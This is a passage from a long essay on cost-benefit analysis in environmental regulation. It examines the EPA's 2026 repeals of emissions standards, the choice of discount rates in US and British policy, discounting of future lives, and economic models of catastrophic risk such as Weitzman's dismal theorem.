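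Arthur van Benthem, an economist at the Wharton School, reached a similar total. Correcting the EPA's assumptions and accounting errors turns its estimated net benefit into a loss of $670 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026). A group of economists had published a critique of the repeal in *Science* in September. SEJ's *Trump Admin Used Bad Logic To Justify Killing Auto Emission Rules* (2026) lists errors they found in the agency's treatment of fuel savings, the price of technology and mileage, all of which can be corrected without putting a dollar value on climate damage.

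The Environmental Defense Fund expects the vehicle repeal to cause $1.5 trillion to $4.2 trillion in climate damage and $170 billion to $500 billion in harm to health by 2055. Its upper estimates assume up to 18 billion extra tons of emissions, more than twice what the EPA predicts, so the lower estimates are easier to defend.

### Power plants and 95,000 deaths

The EPA claimed that the repeal for power plants would save roughly $310 billion. Resources for the Future found that the repeal's costs could exceed its benefits by about $1.5 trillion, even without counting the harm from dirtier air.

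In November 2026, Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell added the effects of air pollution in another part of *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. They estimated that the rollbacks would cause 95,000 premature deaths from 2032 to 2050, mostly in the Midwest and the East. The lost health and climate benefits from the two greenhouse gas repeals together come to over $3.4 trillion, more than five times the savings.

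The 95,000 deaths include the effect of weakening the limits on other pollutants from cars. The EPA had announced plans to reconsider those limits but had not yet changed them. The deaths average 5,000 a year, or about one in every 600 American deaths. Like those from the invented pollutant, they show up only in a calculation, which the EPA has stopped doing.

Fann, Mork and Hubbell valued the health losses from the power plant repeal alone at more than double the EPA's claimed savings, or over $620 billion. The EPA's own estimate in 2025 was $130 billion. The newer model includes rapid growth in demand for electricity, partly from data centers, which probably explains some of the difference because coal and gas plants would run more. The gap supports the agency's complaint about false precision, but both estimates are well above zero.

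The Buckeye Institute had a better objection to counting these benefits. The EPA now considered the 2024 limits impossible to meet on time, and a rule that plants cannot follow will not produce the forecast improvement in air quality. An analyst who accepts this would also have to reconsider the savings, since plants do not spend money on equipment they cannot install. Some might close, which would be expensive but would also cut pollution.

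A cost-benefit test that counts health can still favor the weaker rule. In 2024 the EPA tightened its limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal plants, and estimated $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits against costs of $860 million. It repealed those limits in 2026 without weighing the harm to health, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. On the 2024 estimates, the repeal would still have passed a cost-benefit test unless the limits had at least $430 million in benefits that the EPA did not price.

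### Manipulation and exposure

Critics such as Sinden can take all this as confirmation that officials bend the method to fit their decisions. US vehicle standards have swung back and forth since 2000, and each administration has had a formal analysis to support its position. *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback*, the article in *Science*, attributes the contradictions to selective assumptions rather than new evidence. Supporters of deregulation have made similar complaints. The R Street Institute argued that the Biden administration had understated the cost of the power plant limits and had not properly compared their benefits with domestic costs. Agencies also publicize numbers that favor their decisions. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, its press release opened with the lives saved and a return of up to $77 for every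 dollar.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that it left a record that outsiders could check. The EPA had to write down its oil price, the two and a half years of fuel costs it counted and its figure of 8.3 billion tons, and outsiders used those numbers against it. An agency acting on conviction alone could have announced only that cars would be cheaper, and nobody would have known that one of the EPA's own scenarios showed a loss of $180 billion.

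Both accounts are accurate, but exposing the neglect has not yet changed a decision. The EPA went ahead with the vehicle repeal despite that scenario, and with the power plant repeal 15 months after estimating that the repeal would cost more than it saved. A public record of the neglect is a poor substitute for people who want calculation to protect against neglected harms.

Exposing the omission also depended on conditions that many harms lack. The agency still published emissions data, and epidemiologists had studied fine particles for decades. The people who estimated deaths from those emissions used methods that they or their colleagues had developed at the EPA. If only a few government scientists had studied a pollutant, its omission from the official analysis might go unchallenged.

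### In court

The Natural Resources Defense Council sued within days of the vehicle repeal. Such challenges go to the federal appeals court in Washington, and the Supreme Court will probably make the final decision, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding*. The repeal was still in force in November 2026.

The judges may rule without considering the economics. The EPA mainly argues that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate vehicles to slow climate change, and if that is correct, the size of the benefits is irrelevant. Opponents will rely on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court held 5–4 in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) adds that the Court has since rejected some of the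 agency's climate rules but has never shown interest in undoing the endangerment finding. For power plants, the EPA argues that a later Supreme Court decision, *West Virginia v. EPA*, rules out some of the methods behind the 2024 limits and that the others are not feasible, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Proposes Repeal of Power Plant Endangerment Finding* (2026).

Unclear case law would also make the missing health benefits harder to challenge. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that agencies must consider both costs and benefits but that courts have not said how, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026). If he is right, the EPA could meet this obligation by describing the deaths in words and putting a dollar value only on the savings.

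## Discount rates and the value of distant harms

An agency can count every distant harm and still reduce its value to almost nothing by using a high discount rate. Suppose a policy will cause $1 trillion of damage in exactly 100 years. The present value of that damage is about $138 billion at a discount rate of 2 percent, $52 billion at 3 percent, and $1.2 billion at 7 percent. US agencies have used all three rates since 2023. A program that prevented the damage for $20 billion would easily pass a cost-benefit test at 2 percent and fail badly at 7 percent.

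The discount rate matters less for a disaster that could happen at any time. At $10 million per death, the plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people has an expected harm of $1 billion a year, starting this year. If the plant ran forever, the present value of that harm would be $50 billion at 2 percent, $33 billion at 3 percent and $14 billion at 7 percent. The highest value is 3.5 times the lowest, compared with a factor of 120 for the damage that arrives in a century. Discounting mainly affects harms that are sure to come late, such as most climate damage and cancers that take decades to develop.

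### Two bases for a rate

One way to choose a discount rate is to use the return on private investment. If that return is 7 percent a year after inflation, $100 million grows to $387 million in 20 years. A company that spends the $100 million on filters gives up that growth, so on this view benefits that arrive in 20 years should be worth at least $387 million. This assumes that the money would otherwise have been invested, but companies often pass the cost of a rule on to their customers, who mostly cut back on other purchases. Part of the 7 percent also compensates investors for risk.

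The other basis is social time preference, the rate at which a society will give up consumption now for consumption later. Economists often estimate it from the return on safe government bonds. Someone who lends the government money at 2 percent after inflation is willing to swap $1 this year for $1.02 next year. These bonds return less than private capital because they carry little risk and because taxes take part of what companies earn. Using the bond rate for harms a century away still has a weakness, since bond buyers are usually saving for themselves or their children.

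Economists can account for lost investment without using a 7 percent rate. Suppose a rule costs $100 million, half of which comes out of investment, and each dollar of lost investment eventually costs people $1.20 of consumption. Under the shadow price of capital approach, the analyst raises the cost to $110 million and then discounts everything at the lower rate. This adds 10 percent to the cost, whereas raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent would remove 99 percent of the value of a benefit 100 years away.

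### The Ramsey formula

The mathematician Frank Ramsey published a theory of saving in 1928 that gives a third way to set the rate, without using market returns. The usual formula is

r = ρ + η × g,

where r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The symbol ρ (rho) stands for pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which people's well-being counts for less only because it comes later. The symbol η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

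The British government uses this approach. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, gives its assumptions as 1.5 percent for pure time preference, 1.0 for η and 2.0 percent for growth:

1.5 + 1.0 × 2.0 = 3.5 percent.

With 2 percent annual growth, people in 100 years will be about seven times as rich as people now, so an extra dollar will be worth only about as much to them as 14 cents is to people today. Discounting for pure time preference then reduces that value to about 3 cents.

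Cordes points out that the result depends entirely on the inputs. The best-known example is the disagreement over climate change between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. In his 2006 review for the British government, Stern used 0.1 percent for pure time preference, 1 for η and 1.3 percent for growth, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. Nordhaus preferred values closer to market returns. With 1.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 for η and 2 percent for growth, the formula gives 5.5 percent. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years counts as $249 billion today at Stern's rate and less than $5 billion at 5.5 percent.

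This disagreement is partly moral, about whether a child born in 2100 matters as much as one born today, and partly factual, about how fast the economy will grow. The growth term can be negative. If a disaster made people 1 percent poorer each year, the British values for the other two terms would give a rate of 0.5 percent instead of 3.5. An agency that uses a rate based on steady growth to discount the damage from an economic collapse is assuming that the collapse won't happen. This assumption matters especially when the probability distribution has a fat tail.

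### Why an uncertain rate falls with time

Nobody knows what interest rates or growth will be in 80 years. An analyst should therefore calculate the present value of a future harm at each plausible rate and average the results. Averaging the rates themselves undervalues the distant future, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998.

Suppose the correct discount rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. At 1 percent, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth $370 billion today. At 7 percent, it is worth $1.2 billion. The average of the two values is $185 billion, the same as a single rate of 1.7 percent would give. The average rate, 4 percent, would give only $20 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other delays.

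| Years until the damage | Average present value of $1 trillion | Single rate that gives the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $962 billion | 3.9% |
| 10 | $707 billion | 3.5% |
| 50 | $321 billion | 2.3% |
| 100 | $185 billion | 1.7% |
| 200 | $68 billion | 1.4% |

The single rate falls over time because compounding shrinks the present value much faster at 7 percent than at 1 percent. After a century, nearly all of the average present value comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 percent.

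This works only if a high or low rate tends to last. If the rate were set at random to 1 percent or 7 percent each year, the equivalent rate would stay at 3.9 percent for every delay. Real interest rates do stay high or low for long periods, but how long is an empirical question, and the answer determines how fast the official rate should fall.

The French economist Christian Gollier found a puzzle in Weitzman's argument. If returns over the next century are equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent a year, $1 invested today will grow to either $2.70 or $868. The average is $435, which corresponds to growth of 6.3 percent a year. By this reasoning, the longer a project takes to pay off, the higher the annual return it should have to earn. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010 by considering how much people would value an extra dollar in each case. A century of 7 percent returns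 would probably make people very rich, so extra money would matter less to them than it would after a century of 1 percent returns. Once analysts allow for this, the discount rate still falls over longer periods, as long as changes in the rate are persistent.

### Fifty years of American rates

OMB, which sets the discount rates for most federal analyses, began with 10 percent. Its *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) lowered the rate to 7 percent, based on the return on private investment. Agencies were also supposed to try a higher rate if the main cost of a rule was to reduce business investment.

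Congress tied the discount rate for dams and levees to the yields on long-term government bonds. In 2016 that rate was 3.125 percent, while most other programs used 7 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). Preventing $10 million in flood damage 50 years in the future was worth $2.1 million at 3.125 percent, but would have been worth only $340,000 at 7 percent.

In 2003 OMB told agencies to analyze regulations using discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. Agencies could also use a lower rate when a rule affected later generations. Real interest rates then fell, but the official discount rates did not change. According to OIRA's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, one common measure of the return on government debt was below 3 percent in every quarter after 2003.

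The Biden administration proposed a single default discount rate of 1.7 percent in April 2023 and settled on 2 percent that November. The yield on ten-year Treasury securities, after inflation, averaged 1.7 percent from 1993 to 2022, and OMB added 0.3 percentage points because it had switched to a different measure of inflation (OMB 2023). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025) explains that OMB thought the new measure better reflected how people switch to other goods when prices change. The final text also removed the Ramsey formula, which the draft had offered as an alternative.

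OMB dropped the 7 percent discount rate. OIRA argued that agencies had used it to account for both lost investment and risk, and that better methods now existed for each. According to *Circular A-4* (2025), an article in the *Review of Environmental Economics and Policy*, the new guidance used the shadow price of capital to account for lost investment.

The 2023 rate also declined over time, for Weitzman's reason. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates. In each path, the long-term trend drifted up or down by a random amount every year, typically about 0.2 percentage points, while shorter cycles faded. Averaging the present values across the paths gave a rate of 2.0 percent until 2079, falling in steps to 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172. This made only a modest difference over the first century. Viewed from 2023, $1 trillion of damage in 2123 counted as about $152 billion, compared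 with $138 billion at a constant 2 percent. The same damage in 2172 counted as about $80 billion, compared with $52 billion.

### The return to 3 and 7 percent

Agencies had to use the 2 percent rate for proposed rules from March 2024 and for the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to reinstate its 2003 guidance. OMB did so on February 12, so the 2 percent rate applied to those final rules for only six weeks. On April 8, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 guidance for public investments, including its 7 percent rate.

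The change reached agencies' everyday tools more slowly. The EPA offers software called COBRA that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air. On September 30, 2025, the agency instructed users to enter discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, although the program still defaulted to 2 percent. EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental websites, adds in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that nearly ten months after the president's order, the government had not asked for peer review or public comment on the reversal. Some experts think a federal law requires peer review of such guidance.

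The government still uses lower rates for some of its own decisions. OMB (2026) forecasts real interest rates for 2026 of 1.6 percent on ten-year government debt and 2.0 percent on 30-year debt. Agencies use these rates to decide, for example, whether to lease or buy a building, but not to analyze regulations. If the return on government debt is the right basis for the lower official rate, as the 2003 text assumed, OMB's forecast supports a rate closer to 2 percent than to 3.

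### What the peer reviewers advised

OMB asked nine outside experts to review the draft with the 1.7 percent rate. Blomquist (2025), one of the nine, collects their comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*.

| Reviewer | Main rate suggested | Other advice |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Aldy | None named | A lower rate is reasonable, but use several |
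| Glenn Blomquist | At least 3.4% | Test at least one alternative |
| Cary Coglianese | None named | Consider keeping 3% as one of several |
| Joseph Cordes | 3% | Also test 2% and 4% or 5% |
| Scott Farrow | 3% | Test other rates |
| Kenneth Gillingham | 2% | Don't go back to 3% and 7% |
| William Pizer | 3% | Also test 2% and 4.5% |
| Christina Romer | 2% to 3% | Publish yearly figures so others can try their own rates |
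| W. Kip Viscusi | 2% | Also report results at 3% |

Several reviewers thought 1.7 percent looked more precise than the evidence allowed. Romer and Cordes also thought it was too low because central banks had held down interest rates for much of the period OMB averaged. Blomquist and Gillingham mentioned that many poor people own no government bonds, or face much higher interest rates than people who own them.

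Blomquist concludes that the reviewers nearly agreed on a main rate of about 3 percent. That reading is generous, since only four of the nine proposed 3 percent or more. One of the four, Pizer, started from 2 percent for safe benefits and added 1 percentage point for risk. The reviewers agreed more clearly that agencies should test several rates. In the comments Blomquist quotes, no reviewer recommends 7 percent as the main rate, so the peer review gives little support to either the 1.7 percent draft or the rates that replaced the final version.

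OMB took the advice about precision but kept a single default. In *Peer Review of the Proposed Update of OMB Circular A-4*, Viscusi (2023) complained that raising the rate to 2 percent was the only consequential change after the extensive review, though he and Gillingham had both suggested that rate. Resources for the Future had also supported a rate below 3 percent in its *Public Comments on Updates to Circular A-4 and A-94*.

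The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI 2023), a group that favors less regulation, wanted OMB to admit that choosing a discount rate for society is a value judgment and to delete the 1.7 percent figure. It was right about the value judgment. Bond yields show how people trade their own present consumption for future consumption, and using them to weigh the interests of people in 2150 is a moral decision. But deleting the number does not avoid that decision, because an analyst who adds up costs and benefits from different years without discounting has chosen a rate of zero.

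### British rates

Britain's main rate of 3.5 percent is higher than the lower American rate of 3 percent, but it falls with time. In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to evaluating policies, the rate drops to 3 percent after 30 years, 2.5 percent after 75, and finally 1 percent after 300. Under this schedule, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years has a present value of about $51 billion, almost the same as under the American 3 percent rate. For longer delays, the British schedule gives the future more weight than the American rate does.

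The Green Book uses a separate rate, starting at 1.5 percent, for health and risks to life. The Treasury leaves out the growth term because it does not think a year of healthy life becomes less valuable when people get richer. If the damage were to health, the $1 trillion would count as about $275 billion, over five times as much as other damage would. American guidance has no comparable exception. Under the restored 1992 text, agencies should discount all future benefits, even those they have not expressed in dollars.

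### The social cost of carbon

The discount rate has had its largest effect on the social cost of carbon, since much of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide comes decades or centuries after the emission. The EPA began using estimates of this cost after a court ruling in 2008. The Obama administration set up a group of agencies to produce a common figure, President Trump disbanded the group in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. The estimates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

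| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of agencies, 2010 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $50 |
| EPA, 2019 | United States only | 7% | $1 |
| EPA, 2019 | United States only | 3% | $8 |
| Group of agencies, 2021 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $89 |
| EPA, 2023 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $140 |
| EPA, 2023 | Worldwide | 1.5% | $380 |

The 2010, 2021 and 2023 figures are for a ton emitted in 2030. The 2010 figure is in 2007 dollars, the 2019 figures are in 2016 dollars and the others are in 2020 dollars.

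Discounting explains only part of the differences. The 2019 estimates are low partly because they leave out damage to other countries. Between 2021 and 2023, the estimate at a 2.5 percent rate rose from $89 to $140, a 57 percent increase due to new science and new models. But using a rate of 3 percent instead of 7 percent multiplied the 2019 estimate by eight, and using 1.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent multiplied the 2023 estimate by 2.7. *Circular A-4* similarly reports that moving from 3 to 2 percent can by itself more than double the social cost of carbon.

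These differences can decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. In the EPA's most favorable scenario, the 2026 repeal of vehicle standards would break even if each extra ton of carbon dioxide did about $110 of damage. At $8 per ton, climate damage would hardly affect the result. The Biden administration's main figure was $190 per ton (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*), and at that price the repeal's costs would exceed its benefits.

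The second Trump administration withdrew the $190 figure without proposing another, as part of its wider decision to stop putting a dollar value on climate damage. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) lists the choice of discount rate as one of the uncertainties. The right rate is also uncertain for every other rule whose benefits arrive late, yet OMB still asks agencies to calculate results for those rules at 3 and 7 percent. Doing the same for carbon would have produced a low estimate that critics could have checked.

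### Whether to discount lives

At a discount rate of 2 percent, preventing one death today counts for as much as preventing seven deaths 100 years from now. At 3 percent it counts for as much as preventing 19, and at 7 percent for as much as preventing 868. If saving a statistical life today is worth $10 million, saving one a century from now is worth $11,500 today at 7 percent. Over 500 years, even at 3 percent, preventing one death today outweighs preventing 2.6 million deaths at the end of that period.

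Many philosophers find it absurd to give a death less weight because it happens later. Derek Parfit compared distance in time to distance in space, arguing that nobody thinks a death matters less for each mile between the victim and the person responsible. Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones. Heinzerling and Ackerman add that discounting began as a way to compare sums of money, which can earn interest, whereas a death cannot.

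Supporters of discounting usually answer that they are discounting money too. If saving a life in 20 years will cost $10 million and money earns 3 percent, a government needs to set aside only $5.5 million today. A government that spends $10 million now to prevent that later death could have prevented almost two. This argument is strong when the government could set the money aside, but weaker when nobody does. If a factory avoids buying a $1 million filter and its owners spend the savings on themselves, the people who die of cancer in 2126 get no compensation.

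Refusing to discount lives while discounting costs leads to a different problem, which Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described in 1983. Suppose a health program can always save a life for $10 million. If the government instead invests the $10 million at 3 percent a year, it can save two lives after 24 years and four after 48. Since waiting always looks better, the government never saves anyone. But the paradox depends on the assumption that the cost of saving a life stays the same. People who would have been easy to save this year may die before the money has grown, and the cheapest opportunities may be gone.

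Analysts can answer much of the objection without giving up discounting. Richer people generally pay more to reduce their risk of death, so the value of a statistical life should rise as incomes grow. If it rises by 2 percent a year from $10 million, it reaches about $72 million in a century. Discounted at 3 percent, that is worth $3.8 million today, compared with $520,000 if the value had stayed at $10 million. The British discount rate for health has a similar effect because it leaves out income growth. Much of the apparent disregard for future lives comes from combining a discount rate that includes growth with a value of life that does not grow.

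The remaining part of the discount rate is pure time preference. One defense of it is that humanity might not survive to suffer the harm. The Stern Review uses a rate of 0.1 percent a year to represent this possibility, which implies about a 10 percent chance of extinction within a century. The British Treasury's rate includes one percentage point for catastrophes. Taken literally, this implies a 63 percent chance of a catastrophe within 100 years, although the Treasury also means it to cover wars and new technologies that would make today's projects useless. Someone who thinks extinction is that likely has a reason to spend more on preventing it, so it is a mistake to use the risk only as a reason to discount the future.

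The other main defense is that complete impartiality requires too much sacrifice from people alive now. With no discounting at all, a policy that brought a benefit of $1 a year forever would justify any finite cost, because the benefits would eventually exceed it. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such demands were a reason to let people give some priority to their own generation. But if the economy grows, a positive η already removes much of the problem by giving less weight to extra money for richer descendants. Impartiality then requires large sacrifices mainly when future people would be poor or would not exist.

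It also matters whether the people at risk are the ones paying for protection. When the invented pollutant kills people 20 years after they breathe it, mostly the same people pay for filters and benefit from them. They can reasonably care more about avoiding a risk this year than an equal risk in 20 years, when they might have died of something else. But a harm in 100 years falls on people who have no say in the decision, and preferring one's own present to one's own future does not justify discounting other people's lives.

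### What the public prefers

Survey evidence suggests that discounting future lives is consistent with what most people value. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney asked about 3,000 American households to choose between a program that would save lives now and one that would save more lives later. The median respondent valued saving one person now as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years.

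These answers imply a discount rate of 7.4 percent over 25 years and 3.9 percent over 100 years. The respondents gave future lives much less weight than OMB did in 2023, when it used a rate of 2 percent. At that rate, one life today equals 1.6 lives in 25 years and seven in 100 years. If the survey measured people's real values, the official method would protect future generations more than the public wants.

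People's choices between a program that saves lives now and one that saves lives later may not show how much they value future lives. Some people who chose the present program explained that society would find other ways to save the future victims. They doubted that the later program would be needed, which is different from caring less about the people it would save. Medical progress can be a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but an analyst should include it in the forecast of deaths. Also discounting those deaths steeply because of medical progress would count it twice.

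In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), the psychologist Shane Frederick asked about present and future lives in several ways. He found steep discounting with questions like those Cropper and her colleagues had used. When he asked people directly to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most called the two equally bad. The public can therefore appear to discount future lives steeply or not at all, depending on how the question is asked.

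This evidence doesn't show that the public supports either side. People asked for a direct comparison may give the answer that sounds fair, while people choosing between programs may doubt that the later one will work. Frederick's result does weaken the case for inferring one official rate from a survey, much as the bird survey did for inferring the price of a bird. People seem to believe that lives matter equally but still choose the program that helps sooner, and a government has to decide which response to follow.

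### What experts recommend

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what discount rate to use for climate policy. Their answers averaged about 4 percent but varied widely. He treated that disagreement as uncertainty about the right rate, which led him to recommend about 4 percent for the next five years, falling to 1 percent after 75 years.

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 discounting specialists. The median discount rate the specialists recommended for a safe long-term project was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. Interest rates had fallen since Weitzman's survey, which may explain part of the change. His respondents also included many economists who did not work on discounting.

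Drupp and colleagues also asked the experts for a value for each part of the Ramsey formula. The average answers were 1.1 percent for pure time preference, 1.35 for η and 1.7 percent for growth. Together these give a discount rate of about 3.4 percent, but the experts recommended only 2.3 percent on average. Most of them were evidently not using the simple formula, and some may have lowered their recommended rate because of uncertainty or concern for future generations. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, so many economists share the philosophers' objection to discounting well-being but still favor a positive rate because they expect growth.

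Frikk Nesje, Drupp and colleagues later put similar questions to philosophers and gave the result in the title of a 2023 article, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. EDGI also reports wide support for 2 percent in both fields. Most specialists would therefore support an official who adopted that rate, and the official would not have to settle why it is right. The reasons matter, however, when a harm could leave future people poorer. Experts who accept 2 percent because they expect economic growth would then have to lower their rate, while those who accept it as the market return on safe assets might not.

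## Economic models of catastrophe and their limits

A discount rate based on steady growth assumes that the economy won't collapse. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also assumes that a harm is small compared with the economy and that analysts know roughly how likely it is. Those last two assumptions hold for a plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 100,000 people, but neither holds for a disaster that could ruin a whole country, especially if experts put its probability anywhere between one in a hundred and one in a million. That range alone makes the expected loss uncertain by a factor of 10,000, even before anyone estimates the damage in money.

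### Prices measured on small risks

Nobody can simply scale up the value of a statistical life from small risks to large ones, because people can't pay more than they have. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses a model that takes this limit into account. Suppose η, the Ramsey formula's measure of how quickly extra money loses value, is 2. If a person's value of a statistical life is V times her yearly consumption, the most she would pay to remove a risk of death q is this share of her consumption:

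V × q ÷ (1 + V × q).

When the risk is tiny, the denominator is almost 1, so the formula gives nearly the same answer as multiplying V by q. The table shows the formula's results for someone who consumes $100,000 a year and whose value of a statistical life is $10 million.

| Risk of death removed | Simple multiplication | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,091 |
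| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $90,909 |

She might pay more by selling her house, but her wealth limits what she can pay, while nothing limits what she could demand for accepting a risk. In the same model, no sum of money would persuade her to accept a risk of death above about 1 percent. Some mountaineers accept higher risks without being paid, so the model is only a rough guide. But it shows that Kelman's question about who has the right to the mountain view hardly matters when applied to a one-in-a-million risk and can matter enormously when applied to a large one.

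The same problem affects whole countries. A 1 percent chance of killing all 340 million Americans amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths come to $34 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. In an example from Weitzman, civilization is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption and faces a 0.5 percent chance of destruction. Multiplying these figures gives a value of 500 percent of yearly consumption for removing the risk, which nobody could pay. His model gives 83 percent, which is possible to pay but still enormous.

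### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's main result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns fat tails. Stock prices, for example, have fat tails. According to *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 percent. If prices had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, it would have been about 16 percent.

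The theorem assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing, that nobody can rule out a loss of any size in advance, and that analysts must use a limited number of observations to estimate how widely outcomes could vary. If outcomes followed a bell curve and analysts knew its true spread, the chance of extreme losses would fall fast enough to keep the expected loss finite. Because they have to estimate the spread, they must allow for the possibility that it is much wider than it looks, and this gives the distribution a fat tail. More data helps less with extreme disasters than with ordinary outcomes, because a finite record contains few extreme disasters or none.

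The result then depends on whether the probability of disasters falls faster than their harm grows as they become more severe. With η at 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption as it is to people today. The table multiplies that value by two invented sets of odds.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Slowly falling odds | Value × odds | Quickly falling odds | Value × odds |
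|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

With the quickly falling odds, the products never total more than about 1.11, however many rows an analyst adds. With the slowly falling odds, each row contributes ten times as much as the one above it, so the total has no limit. In Weitzman's model, the odds of extreme losses eventually fall even more slowly. Taken literally, the theorem means that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly.

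Weitzman concludes that analysts who leave out the worst outcomes have to justify doing so, and that these outcomes may matter more than the choice of discount rate. Using 22 studies of climate sensitivity and an allowance for methane escaping from thawing soil, he estimates that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He calls these numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates."

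### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

In his first reply, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to cover many uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he used an example to challenge the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under that assumption, the world should pay even if the chance of an impact were one in 100 billion billion. No society behaves like this, so Nordhaus would treat total ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

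Nordhaus also checked how fat the tail has been in practice, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1 percent. The frequency of falls declined fast enough with their size that the expected loss would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considers higher than people's observed aversion to risk. For the very worst falls, the threshold by his formula is only about 3.4, though that estimate relies partly on one country, Liberia. Countries in collapse could also still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, which might be impossible in a global catastrophe.

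His most useful point for officials is that the theorem doesn't include a policy. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, the losses they would cause are the same whatever a government does, so they shouldn't affect its decision. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much a program would change the odds, as well as how bad the disaster would be.

Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) shows the effect of capping losses in an economic model. It compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming. Both give about a 10 percent chance of 4.5°C or more, but the chance of at least 10°C is 0.7 percent with the thin tail and 4.1 percent with the fat one. Pindyck assumes that 10°C would destroy 91 percent of consumption. The table shows the average future value of an extra dollar, calculated with his formulas, where 1 is its value without warming.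 Each row sets a different minimum below which consumption cannot fall.

| Least consumption possible | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No minimum | 13.0 | Infinite |

Any cap on losses makes the expected harm finite. If the worst case leaves people with 17 percent of today's consumption, a thin-tailed distribution of warming justifies more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it makes moderately bad warming more likely. Pindyck concludes that whether the tail is fat or thin doesn't settle the policy. He adds that if a near-existential threat is reasonably likely and governments can reduce it, they should act without waiting for a debate about utility functions.

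Weitzman had anticipated the cap, and in his own model he sets it using the value people put on survival. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1 percent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for a whole civilization, yet the choice moves the fat-tail result from 63 to 298. Pindyck is right that the infinity comes from an unrealistic assumption, but replacing it with a finite number does not make that number reliable. (Losses this large would need impossible temperatures under Pindyck's damage formula, though other formulas reach them sooner.)

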